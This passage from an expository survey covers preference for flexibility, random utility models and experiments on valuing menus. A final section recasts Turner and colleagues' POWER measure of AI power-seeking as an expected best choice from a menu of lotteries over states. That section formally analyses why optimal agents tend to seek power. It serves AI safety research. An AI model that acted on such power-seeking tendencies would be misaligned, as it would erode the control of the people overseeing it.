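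If confidence were unrelated to demand, both comparisons would give a ratio of 1, which is consistent with any probability of high demand. Sadowski's axiom, *relevant objective states*, excludes this case. It requires that if adding menu A to menu B is worth something in some public state, then there is a public state in which she is not indifferent between A and B. For known φ, he proves that the axiom holds exactly when the probabilities and intensities are unique, apart from a common unit of utility and a separate zero point for each taste. The axiom also holds exactly when there are as many linearly independent distributions πᵢ as there are possible tastes, so ten tastes require at least ten public states. If φ is unknown too, the theorist can recover it by treating the utilities of some prizes, such as a dollar or nothing, as constant.

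The weak point is the assumption that confidence does not affect the utilities. Sadowski shows that it puts no restriction on choices between contracts, which also means that such choices can never refute it. A second retailer might think high and low demand equally likely at both levels of confidence, while the importance of getting the right order varies with confidence as well as demand:

| Confidence | Demand | First retailer: probability × intensity | Second retailer: probability × intensity | Product |
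|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 0.8 × 1 | 0.5 × 1.6 | 0.8 |
| high | low | 0.2 × 2 | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.4 |
| low | high | 0.4 × 1 | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.4 |
| low | low | 0.6 × 2 | 0.5 × 2.4 | 1.2 |

The two retailers rank all contracts identically. Sadowski acknowledges that true intensities may vary with the public state, and he treats using his probabilities to forecast later choices as an additional assumption. He applies his theorem mainly to contracts, where economists often assume that two parties share beliefs about each other's future tastes. The theorem ties those beliefs to how each party ranks contracts.

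### Watching what she orders

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, add data on what the person later chooses from each menu. If her tastes vary from night to night, her choices look random to an observer. Their frequencies reveal how likely each taste is but not how strong, because she orders her favorite dish whether she likes it slightly more than the others or much more. The ranking of menus reveals each taste's probability multiplied by its intensity, so the ranking and the choice frequencies together determine both.

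Suppose a diner is indifferent between a restaurant that serves only steak and one that serves only chicken. When a restaurant serves both, she orders steak on 80 percent of nights. Let D(steak) be the utility she gains from having steak instead of chicken when she wants steak, and D(chicken) the reverse gain when she wants chicken. Her indifference means that

π(steak) · D(steak) = π(chicken) · D(chicken)

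The frequencies give π(steak) = 0.8 and π(chicken) = 0.2, so D(chicken) is four times D(steak). She rarely wants chicken, but her preference for it is strong when she does. If she ordered each dish half the time, the same indifference would mean the two gains were equal. A manager who only counted orders would wrongly conclude that steak alone suits her much better than chicken alone.

This calculation assumes that she forecasts her own tastes correctly. Another diner might mistakenly believe that she will want steak and chicken equally often, and care equally about both. She too would be indifferent between the two restaurants and order steak on 80 percent of nights. Ahn and Sarver's conditions concern which tastes occur, not how often, so no data of this kind could reveal her mistake. They present the match between beliefs and frequencies as a choice of scale, and argue that observed choices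 are a better benchmark than a convention about utilities. That seems right, but the "four times" figure is accurate only if the first diner's forecasts are.

Two axioms link the ranking to the later choices:

1. If adding an option to a menu makes it strictly better, she sometimes chooses that option from the larger menu.
2. If she sometimes chooses an added option, and would still sometimes choose it after any small enough change to the option and the menu, then adding it makes the menu strictly better.

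The extra clause in the second axiom deals with ties. A diner who faces two identical steaks may pick either one, but removing one from the menu leaves her no worse off. A slight improvement to the first steak would stop her from ever choosing the second, so the axiom doesn't apply.

Ahn and Sarver assume that a decision maker's ranking of menus has an additive representation and that her choice frequencies fit random expected-utility tastes, with finitely many tastes in each. They prove that the first axiom holds exactly when every taste she anticipates also occurs, and the second exactly when she anticipates every taste that occurs. If both hold, one set of tastes, probabilities and utilities explains both her ranking and her choice frequencies. They take the probabilities from her choices and rescale the utilities so that probability times utility still fits her ranking of menus.

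### Tastes she overlooks

The axioms can also fail separately, which gives Ahn and Sarver a test for unforeseen contingencies that a ranking of menus alone cannot provide. For example, a diner might never pay extra for a restaurant that also serves fish, yet order fish one night in ten when it is available, and not because of a tie. She satisfies the first axiom and violates the second. Ahn and Sarver represent her as having completely overlooked one of her tastes, while her beliefs about the others match their relative frequencies. The probability of the overlooked taste can be inferred from her orders, but its intensity cannot, because she attached no value to fish when she chose the menu.

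The opposite case is a diner who pays to have salad on the menu but never orders it. She may have been wrong about her future tastes, or she may value the freedom to choose for its own sake, and her behavior is the same either way.

Such data are hard to collect because measuring frequencies requires repeated choices. A diner who discovers that she likes fish will start to pay for it, and her ranking of menus will change while the observer is still recording her orders. Ahn and Sarver recognize this problem and suggest that any choice-based model of unforeseen contingencies will face it. They also restrict their model to people who are never made worse off by extra options, which excludes temptation.

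### Choice probabilities as slopes

The coupon for steak illustrates a general result about *random utility models*, which economists use to study choices among products, jobs and ways to travel. In the most common version, option j has utility vⱼ + εⱼ, where vⱼ is a fixed part and εⱼ is a random shock that differs between people or occasions. Each possible list of shocks is a taste, and the expected best choice is

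W(v) = E[ maxⱼ (vⱼ + εⱼ) ]

Raise vⱼ by a small amount h. The highest utility rises by h when option j is best and otherwise stays the same, so W rises by h times the probability that j is best. The derivative of the expected best choice with respect to an option's utility is therefore the probability of choosing that option:

∂W/∂vⱼ = P(j)

This is the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem, after work from 1977 and 1978. The usual version requires shocks that produce no ties. *How McFadden met Rockafellar and learnt to do more with less* (Sørensen and Fosgerau, 2020) proves a version for any distribution of shocks. Where ties have positive probability, W can have a kink, and its possible slopes there are exactly the choice probabilities that ways of breaking ties can produce. For example, with two identical steaks and no shocks, W is the larger of v₁ and v₂. At v₁ = v₂, its slope with respect to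 v₁ can be anything from 0 to 1, and so can the probability that she picks the first steak.

The theorem avoids the confound because one unit of vⱼ adds the same utility under every taste, as the dollar did in the coupon example.

A particular choice of shocks gives a simple formula. Suppose they are independent and each has the standard Gumbel distribution, under which the probability of a shock of at most t is exp(−e⁻ᵗ). The highest utility is at most m only if every option's utility is, and multiplying those probabilities gives

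exp( −e⁻ᵐ · Σⱼ exp(vⱼ) )

This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by ln Σⱼ exp(vⱼ). The mean of a standard Gumbel shock is about 0.577, so

W(v) = ln Σⱼ exp(vⱼ) + 0.577…

Differentiating gives P(j) = exp(vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ), the *logit* formula for choice probabilities. The logarithm is called the *log-sum*. *The logsum as an evaluation measure* explains how analysts convert it into money when utility is linear in income. They divide the log-sum by the utility of an extra unit of income to get consumer surplus, apart from a constant, and then add up the results over a weighted sample of the population.

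Transport planners also use the log-sum as a measure of accessibility. *Using the logsum to explore transport equity in public transport planning* (2025) defines the accessibility of a zone i in Ireland as log Σⱼ exp(Vᵢⱼ), where Vᵢⱼ is the utility of traveling from i to destination j. The travel options include driving, public transport, park and ride, and walking. Each zone is treated as a menu of trips, and its score measures the utility residents can expect from the best one.

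Adding an option always raises the log-sum, though a poor option adds little. If a menu has one bus of utility 0, adding a walk of utility −5 raises the log-sum by less than 0.01, while adding an equally good train raises it by ln 2, or about 0.69. But adding a second bus that differs only in color also raises it by 0.69, because the formula gives each option an independent shock, even though a traveler who doesn't care about color gains nothing from the second bus.

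### From choices back to the value of a menu

If some option has the same known utility in every mood, an observer can compute the value of a menu from later choices alone. The observer adds a test option of utility t to the menu, varies t from 0 to 1, and records how often the person still chooses something from the original menu. When this frequency is plotted against t, the area under the curve is the expected utility of the best choice from the original menu. *Random Choice and Private Information* (Lu 2016) showed this for a person who learns something about the world before choosing, and also showed how to derive choice frequencies from the values of menus.

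For example, suppose the earlier diner, who gets 0.95 from pasta in any mood, has a menu with only chicken and pasta. When t is below 0.95, she always prefers something on the menu to the test option. When t is between 0.95 and 1, she does so only on chicken nights, which occur with frequency 0.1. The area is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.955, the same value as before.

*Scrutiny and Conservatism* applies this method to people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu because others will judge them in hindsight. In one example, a doctor can add an experimental treatment to the ones she considers. This raises the expected outcome for her patient from 6 to 6.5, but it also raises the expected gap between what she achieves and the best possible result in hindsight from 2 to 3.5. If she subtracts K for each unit of the gap, she leaves the treatment out when K is greater than 1/3. Her ranking of menus generally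 determines only the smallest K and the least informative evidence consistent with it, since better evidence combined with harsher scrutiny can produce the same ranking. But scrutiny doesn't affect which treatment she picks once she has her evidence, so how often she picks each one shows how good that evidence is. If she ever prefers a smaller menu, her ranking of menus then determines K.

### Lost options

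For plain dishes without lotteries, the link between choice frequencies and flexibility has a neat form. Write p(x, B) for the frequency with which a person chooses x from menu B. The *Block–Marschak polynomial* for an option x and a menu A is an alternating sum over all the menus B that contain A:

K(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(number of options in B but not in A) · p(x, B)

If a random utility model generated the frequencies, this sum is the probability that she likes x best in A and likes every option outside A better than x. A full set of frequencies fits some random utility model exactly when none of these sums is negative. Billot and Thisse (2005), in *Stochastic Rationality and Möbius Inverse*, showed that each sum is also the probability of a loss of flexibility caused by deleting an option. When A omits only one dish, such as steak, the sum is p(x, A) minus the frequency of x on the full menu,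 which is how often she chooses x only because steak is unavailable.

The size of the loss is a separate matter, and here the values of menus come in. They determine the weights λ(A) described earlier, in which the probability of the tastes that put A on top multiplies the drop in utility to the best dish outside A. For the diner with pasta as a fallback, orders supply the first factor:

| Missing dishes | Dish she settles for | Probability, from orders | Weight, from menu values | Drop in utility |
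|---|---|---|---|---|
| steak | pasta | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| steak and pasta | chicken | 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.95 |
| chicken | pasta | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| chicken and pasta | steak | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.95 |

Dividing each weight by its probability gives the intensity in the last column. When several tastes rank the same dishes at the top, the result is only their average drop.

### What choice data can identify

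Even complete data on how often people choose each plain option from every menu may not reveal how tastes are distributed. Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (2025), recall an example by Peter Fishburn with four options. In one population, half the people rank them a, b, c, d and half b, a, d, c. In another, half rank them a, b, d, c and half b, a, c, d. The two populations choose each option from each menu with the same frequency. They differ only in whether the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d. Nobody chooses c or d from a menu that contains a or b, so no single choice reveals both how a person ranks a and b and how she ranks c and d.

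An analyst can restore uniqueness by ruling out some rankings in advance. Chambers and Turansick prove that with n options, at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 rankings can remain. The limit is 18 of the 24 possible rankings for four options, 50 of 120 for five, and 1,794 of 362,880 (less than half a percent) for nine.

With lotteries, restricting tastes to expected utility is enough to recover their distribution from choice frequencies, and Lin gives a short proof. Suppose the prizes are $0, $50 and $100. Set the utility of $0 to 0 and of $100 to 1 under every taste, so tastes differ only in the utility u of $50. A person prefers $50 for certain to a chance t of $100 exactly when u is greater than t, so the frequency of this choice at every t gives the distribution of u. With more prizes, similar comparisons give the distribution of every weighted sum of the utilities, and a theorem by Cramér and Wold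 shows that these determine the joint distribution. Setting the best prize to 1 under every taste is again a convention, so the choice frequencies don't reveal the intensities.

Real data are usually less complete. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2026), in *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives*, study the common practice of combining all unrecorded choices into one "outside option". In their example, people choose c over a one time in three, but choose c half the time when b is also available. No random utility model allows this, because adding an option cannot make people choose c more often. If an analyst merges c with another unrecorded option, d, the merged option has a share of two thirds whether the alternative is a, b or both, so the data look consistent with random utility.

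Azrieli and Rehbeck (2025), in *Marginal stochastic choice*, consider an analyst who knows how often each menu was available and how often people chose each option overall, but not which choices came from which menus. A grocery chain's sales and stock records might provide such data. With only these data, random utility implies nothing testable beyond the obvious requirement that people choose from any set of options at least as often as the menu contains nothing else. If the analyst assumes the logit formula, the data often determine its parameters but can almost never show that the formula is wrong.

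People also choose their own menus, which makes the two kinds of data harder to combine. Diners at a steakhouse order steak more often than the general public would if it ate there. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) studies data in which menus depend on tastes in this way. If the same rule assigns menus in several markets whose tastes differ enough, the frequencies of menus and choices determine both the rule and what people would have chosen from menus assigned independently of their tastes. This condition on the markets, like Sadowski's on public states, requires enough independent variation in how common each taste is.

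## Do people choose among menus in this way?

The theorems establish which rankings of menus have the form of an expected best choice, but not whether people rank menus this way. Experiments have mostly tested whether extra options ever make a menu worse and whether people act on the tastes they planned for. Experiments have also shown that people pay to keep options open for reasons other than uncertainty about their tastes.

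### Paying for a choice of targets

Dean and McNeill (2014) tested the theory in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* using workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small jobs for pay. The job was adding pairs of three-digit numbers in sessions of up to 15 minutes. A Low contract paid 20 cents for 20 correct sums, a High contract paid 40 cents for 50, and a Flex contract offered both targets. Workers could also do nothing and earn nothing, so each contract was a menu of combinations of work and pay. The Flex menu was the union of the other two.

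The 239 workers did one session under each contract. They then chose repeatedly between two contracts, one of which came with a small side payment, and the experimenters used one of these choices, drawn at random, for a fourth session. A worker strictly preferred a contract if she would give up at least a cent to have it. Earnings averaged $1.35, and with so little at stake many workers answered carelessly. Dean and McNeill dropped 115 of them for failing basic checks, such as turning down an extra 50 cents to get a contract that could pay at most 40. The other 124 ranked the contracts as follows:

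| Ranking | Workers | Share | Share if every answer were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flex better than both Low and High | 43 | 35% | 6% |
| Flex better than one and tied with the other | 40 | 32% | 6% |
| No strict preference | 23 | 19% | 13% |
| Low or High better than Flex | 7 | 6% | 16% |
| Intransitive | 11 | 9% | 59% |

A worker who ranks contracts by the best choice expected from them can have the first ranking only if she has at least two possible tastes, while one taste is enough for the next two. The seven workers who preferred a smaller contract violated monotonicity. Temptation is one possible reason, since a worker who fears settling for the easy target may want a contract without it. The preference for flexibility was more common among all 239 workers (43 percent), so dropping the careless ones did not create it.

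Dean and McNeill also made the low target easier. Workers would pay 3.9 cents on average to add a target of 20 sums to the High contract, and 5.4 cents to add a target of 5 sums with the same pay. The theory predicts a rise, because the easier target is at least as good in every mood. Across all versions, 48 percent of workers showed a strict preference for flexibility at least once.

The next question is whether workers used the targets they would pay for, as Ahn and Sarver's theorem requires. Under the Flex contract, they largely did:

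| Target | Used by workers who would pay to add it | Used by workers who would not |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sums | 37% | 9% |
| 50 sums | 77% | 42% |

Dean and McNeill also looked in the other direction, excluding workers who were indifferent among all the contracts. Of the remaining workers who did 20 sums under Flex, 96 percent would pay to add the 20-sum target to High. Of those who did 50, 83 percent would pay to add the 50-sum target to Low.

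This is good evidence that the rankings and the choices have a common source, but it is weaker than a test of one person's forecasts. Because each worker had only one assigned session under Flex, the frequencies describe groups of people. The sessions also came before the questions about contracts, so the rankings matched what workers had already done. Someone who had just used the low target could have asked for it again out of habit.

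A single session also cannot show whether people want flexibility because their tastes are uncertain or because they like having a choice. Of the workers who did 50 sums under Flex, 47 percent would still pay to have the low target too. They may have expected to be lazier next time, or simply liked having two targets.

A further treatment helps separate these explanations. Of its 149 workers, 61 passed the checks. The high target was 30 sums in one version and 70 in another. In a third, the computer picked one of these numbers at random after the worker chose her contract but before she started work. With the random target, 41 percent wanted flexibility, compared with 23 percent when the target was 30 and 16 percent when it was 70. A liking for choice cannot explain the increase, because Flex offered two targets in every version. But the added uncertainty was about the job rather than the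 worker's tastes, so the treatment does not show how much of the original 35 percent came from uncertain tastes.

Dean and McNeill found little sign that workers wanted the low target because they doubted they could finish 50 sums in time. Workers who had been too slow for 50 sums in at least one session wanted flexibility less often than the others (17 percent against 39 percent), though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.087).

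### Indecision and postponed choices

A person may also want to keep two options because she cannot decide between them. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, describes an experiment with Anthony Ziegelmeyer in which subjects came to two sessions. They could commit at once to either a sure gain or a lottery with two equally likely gains, or they could postpone the choice. Committing at once earned a small bonus, so anyone who postponed strictly preferred the menu of both options to either one alone.

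In *Are preferences incomplete?* (2004), Danan and Ziegelmeyer report that two thirds of the subjects whose choices fit their theory were indecisive to some degree. Measured indecision averaged about 17 percent and did not depend noticeably on how risky the lottery was. In *Are preferences complete?* (2006), they again found significant indecision when postponing had a small cost.

Danan assumes that a person cannot compare two options exactly when she would rather postpone the choice than commit to either. In Kreps's theory, the same behavior reveals uncertainty about future tastes. A subject who knows what she wants today, but suspects that she will feel more like gambling at the next session, would also give up the bonus. The experiment therefore supports a preference for flexibility but does not establish its cause.

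Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, argue that the effect of indecision depends on whether a person expects to resolve it before she has to choose. If she does, the longer menu is useful. If she expects to be just as torn when the time comes, having both options may only be unpleasant. Their extreme case is the mother in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom a camp officer forces to choose which of her two children will live. The possible motives suggest different rankings of two options, x and y:

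| Motive | Ranking |
|---|---|
| She expects to find out which one she wants | {x, y} is better than {x} and better than {y} |
| She likes having a choice | the same, even if she would always pick x |
| She expects to remain torn, and dislikes it | {x} and {y} are each better than {x, y} |
| She prefers x, but y will tempt her | {x} is better than {x, y}, which is at least as good as {y} |

Menu rankings can therefore separate lasting indecision from temptation if the experimenter asks about both single options. Telling the first two motives apart requires repeated observations of what the person later picks. In *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences* (2022), Arlegi and colleagues report an experiment in which subjects' attitudes to choice varied with the menu, depending on how they ranked the options in it. Sorting people into those who like flexibility and those who avoid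 it may therefore be a mistake.

Some recent experiments test for indecision without relying on postponement. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) worked out which choices under uncertainty are possible for broad classes of people who can rank all the alternatives. Subjects often made other choices. Halevy and colleagues take this as evidence that those subjects could not rank the alternatives, and conclude that people who deliberately randomize do so out of a mixture of indifference, hedging and indecision.

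Adeney (2026) studied why people choose a mixture of two lotteries over both of the originals, which expected utility theory rules out. Fewer than 15 percent of observations fit a real taste for mixing, while about 75 percent fit stochastic choice, in which people have strict preferences but act on them with noise. Such noise can make choice frequencies a misleading guide to tastes. If a diner orders chicken by mistake one night in ten, the frequencies are the same as if she wanted it on those nights, but having it on the menu does her no good.

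### Doors that threaten to close

People also pay to keep options that they have little reason to want. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had players earn money in a computer game with three doors. Clicking on a door took the player into a room, where each click paid a random amount. Players had a fixed number of clicks, usually 100, so every move between rooms cost them one payment. In one version, the doors were always available. In the other, a door shrank each time the player clicked in another room, and it disappeared if she ignored it for 15 clicks.

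In the first experiment, with 157 people, all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average. Players moved 16.7 times when doors could disappear, which cost them 14 percent of their possible earnings, and 7.5 times when doors couldn't, which cost them 8 percent. Some exploring was sensible, since players did not know the averages. In the second experiment, with 105 people, the researchers therefore told some players that the averages were equal and gave others 50 practice clicks. Both groups still moved more when doors could disappear.

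The third experiment, with 86 people, charged some players an extra 3 cents for each move. Players still moved more with the threat than without it, 13.3 times compared with 5.4. Shin and Ariely say that the fee doubled the cost of moving. But the payoffs they list for this experiment average 10 cents a click, so the fee would have raised the cost by 30 percent.

The fourth experiment bears most directly on the theory. It had 91 players, rooms that paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average, and three versions in which a player could bring back a lost door:

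| Version | Average number of moves |
|---|---|
| Doors always available | 6.06 |
| Doors disappear for good | 12.76 |
| Doors disappear, free to bring back | 10.38 |
| Doors disappear, 6 cents to bring back | 13.00 |
| Doors disappear, 30 cents to bring back | 12.12 |

If bringing back a door is free, a player has the same options later as if the door had never disappeared. Someone who cares only about the best choice she can expect should behave the same in both versions, but players moved significantly more when doors disappeared. Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike losing an option, and that this dislike matters more here than a desire for flexibility. With about 18 players in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller role for flexibility. Even so, it shows that someone who pays to keep an option open is not necessarily uncertain about her tastes.

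Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, defend the players, pointing out that the original rooms were very hard to tell apart, while having three doors suggested a real choice. They ran a similar game in which 63 students visited three imaginary casinos. The threat of losing rooms raised the average number of moves from 5.5 to 8.9 in a casino where payoffs were said to be stable. The effect was much larger where students were told, falsely, that machines paid less with use. Keeping a fallback makes sense for someone who expects her current machine to pay less as she uses it. But Neth and colleagues did not test a version in which players could return to lost rooms for free, so their explanation does not account for Shin and Ariely's most informative comparison.

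### When a longer menu is worth less

The clearest evidence against monotonicity comes from Le Lec and Tarroux's *On Attitudes to Choice* (2020), which measured how much subjects valued menus of options such as access to websites. Their earlier working paper, *On attitude towards choice*, describes the measure as the payment a subject would accept in place of the menu. On average, subjects valued a menu significantly less than its best item alone, and adding an inferior item lowered the value further.

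People also valued a menu more when its inferior items were better. This is hard to explain by temptation or regret, since a more attractive alternative should then lower the menu's value more. Le Lec and Tarroux suggest that people either fear choosing badly or judge a menu by a rough impression of everything on it.

Both suggestions fit the pattern. Suppose a subject's favorite website is worth 5 to her, another is worth 3, and she expects to pick the second by mistake a tenth of the time. The menu of both is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8. If she instead judges the menu by its average item, it is worth 4. Either way, the menu is worth less than the favorite alone, and its value rises if the second website improves.

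The experiment left little room for flexibility to matter, as the version in Le Lec's *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019) acknowledges. Subjects chose from a menu almost immediately after valuing it, so they had little reason to expect their tastes to change. The results show that many people dislike choosing when they already know what they want. With a longer delay, the value of flexibility might outweigh this dislike.

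Larger menus may also change what people want. Le Lec, Lumeau and Tarroux (2021), in *How choice proliferation affects revealed preferences*, asked subjects to rank familiar and unfamiliar items. In an earlier version, included in Le Lec's collection, the items were websites and the menus had four or eight of them. Subjects preferred familiar items more often in the larger menus, however much information they could get about the items. Kreps's formula assumes that the utility of an option depends on the person's taste but not on the other options on the menu. This result counts against that assumption, which experiments on monotonicity take for granted.

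Researchers still dispute how common such effects are. Choice overload is the idea that too many options make people worse off, and Le Lec and colleagues mention two reviews of research on it that reached nearly opposite conclusions. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that the usual tests are too weak to detect it reliably. They built stronger tests from the conditions that choice frequencies must satisfy under random utility, and found strong evidence of overload in a new experiment.

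### What a violation shows

The model fails to describe a subject who would pay to shorten her menu. Her ranking is consistent with Kreps's theorem, which implies that nobody who ranks menus by the best choice expected from them would rank them as she does.

Redescribing the options can reconcile a preference for a shorter menu with monotonicity, but this is useful only with an independent account of the burden of choosing. For example, "my favorite website, after comparing it with five others" might be a different, worse option than "my favorite website". The longer menu would then not contain the shorter one, so a subject who preferred the shorter one would not violate monotonicity. If every addition to a menu changes the options already on it, however, no experiment could test whether extra options hurt.

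None of these experiments tested ordinal submodularity. In Dean and McNeill's setting, a worker would violate it by being indifferent between the High contract and a contract that pays nothing, but willing to pay to have Flex instead of Low. The high target would then be worth nothing by itself but valuable when added to the low target. Dean and McNeill's questions did not include a contract that pays nothing, and they could not distinguish indifference from a preference worth less than a cent.

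A test of ordinal submodularity needs to identify ties between menus, so better methods for finding them would help. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects could select several options from the same menu, to separate indifference from indecision. A similar procedure for choices between menus could identify the ties.

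## How does average optimal value in decision processes fit the same form?

The experiments tested whether people rank menus by the best choice they expect from them. Research on artificial intelligence also uses this average, as a measure of an agent's power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied when an agent that pursues its goals as well as possible will tend to gain control over its surroundings. They measured how much control a situation gives the agent by the expected best choice from a menu of lotteries.

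### Decision processes

A *Markov decision process* models an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states and picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. (Here a state, now written s, is a situation the agent can be in, not a taste.) A *policy* specifies an action for every state. A *reward function* R assigns a number R(s) to each state, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps from now count γᵗ times as much as a reward now.

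A policy's *visit distribution* f records how much discounted time the agent expects to spend in each state:

f(s′) = Σₜ γᵗ · (probability of being in s′ after t steps), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

For example, suppose the agent starts in s, moves to another state b on the first step, and stays there forever. Then f is 1 for s and γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) for b, which is 9 when γ = 0.9.

The policy's total discounted reward is the sum of f(s′) · R(s′) over all states, or f·r for short, where r is the list of rewards. The *optimal value* of a state is the highest total the agent can get from there:

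V*(s) = max { f·r : f in F(s) }

Here F(s) is the set of visit distributions that policies can produce from s.

Optimal value measures how well the agent can pursue one particular goal. Turner and colleagues start from the "dispositional" view in philosophy, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they therefore average over goals. The *average optimal value* of a state is

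E[ max { f·r : f in F(s) } ]

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution D. They require the rewards to stay within fixed bounds, so that this average exists.

### What the rescaling repairs

Turner and colleagues point out two problems with average optimal value as a measure of power. It includes the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent can do nothing about. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the entries of f add up to 1/(1 − γ). They correct both problems in a measure they call POWER:

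POWER(s) = E[ max { (1 − γ)/γ · (f − eₛ)·r : f in F(s) } ]

The list eₛ has a 1 for state s and 0 for every other state, so subtracting it removes the initial visit to s. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result on the same scale as the rewards. Average optimal value is therefore the expected starting reward plus γ/(1 − γ) times POWER.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent is in a state it can never leave. Its average optimal value is 5 if γ = 0.9, 50 if γ = 0.99 and 500 if γ = 0.999. Its POWER is 1/2 in all three cases.

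Removing the starting reward can also reverse a comparison between two states. Suppose γ = 0.5 and a hilltop has expected reward 1 but leads only to a swamp with expected reward 0, where the agent stays. A cellar has expected reward 0 and leads only to a garden with expected reward 0.5, where the agent also stays. The hilltop has the higher average optimal value (1 against 0.5), but the cellar has more POWER (0.5 against 0). If every state has the same expected reward, the two measures rank states identically for any given γ.

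### From policies to lotteries

Turner and colleagues describe visit distributions as the agent's available "options". A short derivation from their definitions shows that these are also options in the economists' sense.

Take a visit distribution f and remove the visit at the start. What remains is discounted time from the first step onward, so no entry is negative, and the entries add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. So

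β = (1 − γ)/γ · (f − eₛ)

is a lottery over states. To see what it means, imagine that the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. Then β(s′) is the probability that the agent is in s′ when it ends. The product β·r is the expected utility of this lottery for someone whose utility for each state is its reward.

Let L(s) be the set of lotteries that policies can produce from s. Then

POWER(s) = E[ max { β·r : β in L(s) } ]

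This is the expected best choice from the menu L(s), and its parts match those of the economists' model:

| Choice among menus | Decision process |
|---|---|
| dish | state of the process |
| lottery over dishes | lottery over states produced by a policy |
| menu | L(s), the lotteries available from state s |
| taste | reward function |
| probabilities of tastes | distribution D over reward functions |
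| expected best choice | POWER |

Multiplying average optimal value by 1 − γ gives it the same form, except that every lottery on the menu gives the starting state an extra probability of 1 − γ.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that POWER is a weighted average of the rewards the agent can expect at each future step if it acts optimally for whichever reward function it has. The weight on step t is (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, which is also the probability that the imagined process ends at that step.

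The order of the average and the maximum matters here, as it did for the diner who could order in advance. In POWER the maximum comes first, so the agent knows its reward function before it picks a policy. If it had to pick a policy first, and rewards were independent and uniform from 0 to 1, every state would have an expected reward of 1/2. Every policy gives a lottery over states, so committing to any policy would also be worth 1/2. The value of keeping its choice open is therefore the agent's POWER minus 1/2. Turner and colleagues make a related point using a version of POWER that they define for imperfect agents. By this measure, an agent that knows nothing about its environment and acts at random whatever its reward function gets only the mean reward.

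### One, two and three final states

An *absorbing* state is one the agent can never leave. Suppose the agent can move in one step from s to any of n absorbing states and has no other actions. If it moves to b, the lottery β gives b for certain, whatever the value of γ. The menu L(s) then consists of n sure outcomes, like a menu of plain dishes.

If the rewards are again independent and uniform from 0 to 1, POWER is the expected highest of n draws. All n draws are at most m with probability mⁿ, so the highest draw is on average

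∫₀¹ (1 − mⁿ) dm = n/(n + 1)

| Absorbing states within reach | POWER | Gain from the last one added | Average optimal value if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | – | 5 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 7.25 |

The gains shrink, as they must for any expected best choice. The POWER values also pass the stricter test with weights on sets of options, since each single state and each pair has a weight of 1/12. These weights are equal because the three rewards divide the interval from 0 to 1 into four parts, each with an average length of 1/4. The part between the highest and second-highest rewards gives the three single states a total weight of 1/4, and the part between the second-highest and lowest rewards gives the three pairs the same total.

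Menus in decision processes often contain real lotteries as well as sure outcomes. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent is in state a and can either stay or step to state b, but from b it has to step back to a. Its menu has two items. If it stays, it gets a for certain. If it keeps alternating, it gets b with probability 1/(1 + γ) and a with probability γ/(1 + γ). The reward of b exceeds that of a by 1/6 on average, counting the difference as 0 when b is worse, so

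POWER(a) = 1/2 + 1/6 · 1/(1 + γ)

POWER falls from nearly 2/3 when γ is close to 0 to nearly 7/12 when γ is close to 1. A patient agent gains less from b because it can be there only every other step. If the agent could also stay in b, its menu would include the option of b for certain, and POWER would be 2/3 for every γ.

### Why more options never lower POWER

POWER is monotone, like any expected best choice, because adding lotteries to a menu cannot lower the maximum under any reward function and therefore cannot lower the average.

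The proof makes no assumption about D or γ. Adding an action anywhere in the process, while leaving the rest unchanged, cannot reduce the POWER of any state, because the agent can still follow all its old policies. The proof does not cover a move from one state to another, because such a move replaces the agent's whole menu.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines power by inclusion. One decision tree gives an agent at least as much power as another if it makes available every lottery that the other does. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more than 50 percent likely, but not certain, to choose an action that makes a strictly larger set of lotteries available.

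Because POWER is monotonic, it never contradicts this definition. But it also compares states when neither set of lotteries contains the other, which is usually the case, and those comparisons depend on the distribution of rewards. State s has at least as much POWER as s′ under every distribution only if the agent can get every lottery that s′ offers from s, either directly or by randomizing. Suppose s′ offers a lottery that the agent cannot get from s in either way. Then some reward function ranks that lottery above everything available from s. If D gives that reward function probability 1, s′ has more POWER.

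Sets of lotteries are easier to compare when γ approaches 1. The lottery β then gives the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state, and the number of steps it takes to reach a state no longer matters. Turner proves that in this limit, if the agent can be sure of reaching one state from another, the starting state has at least as much POWER as the one it reaches. If the agent can get from every state to every other, all states have the same POWER.

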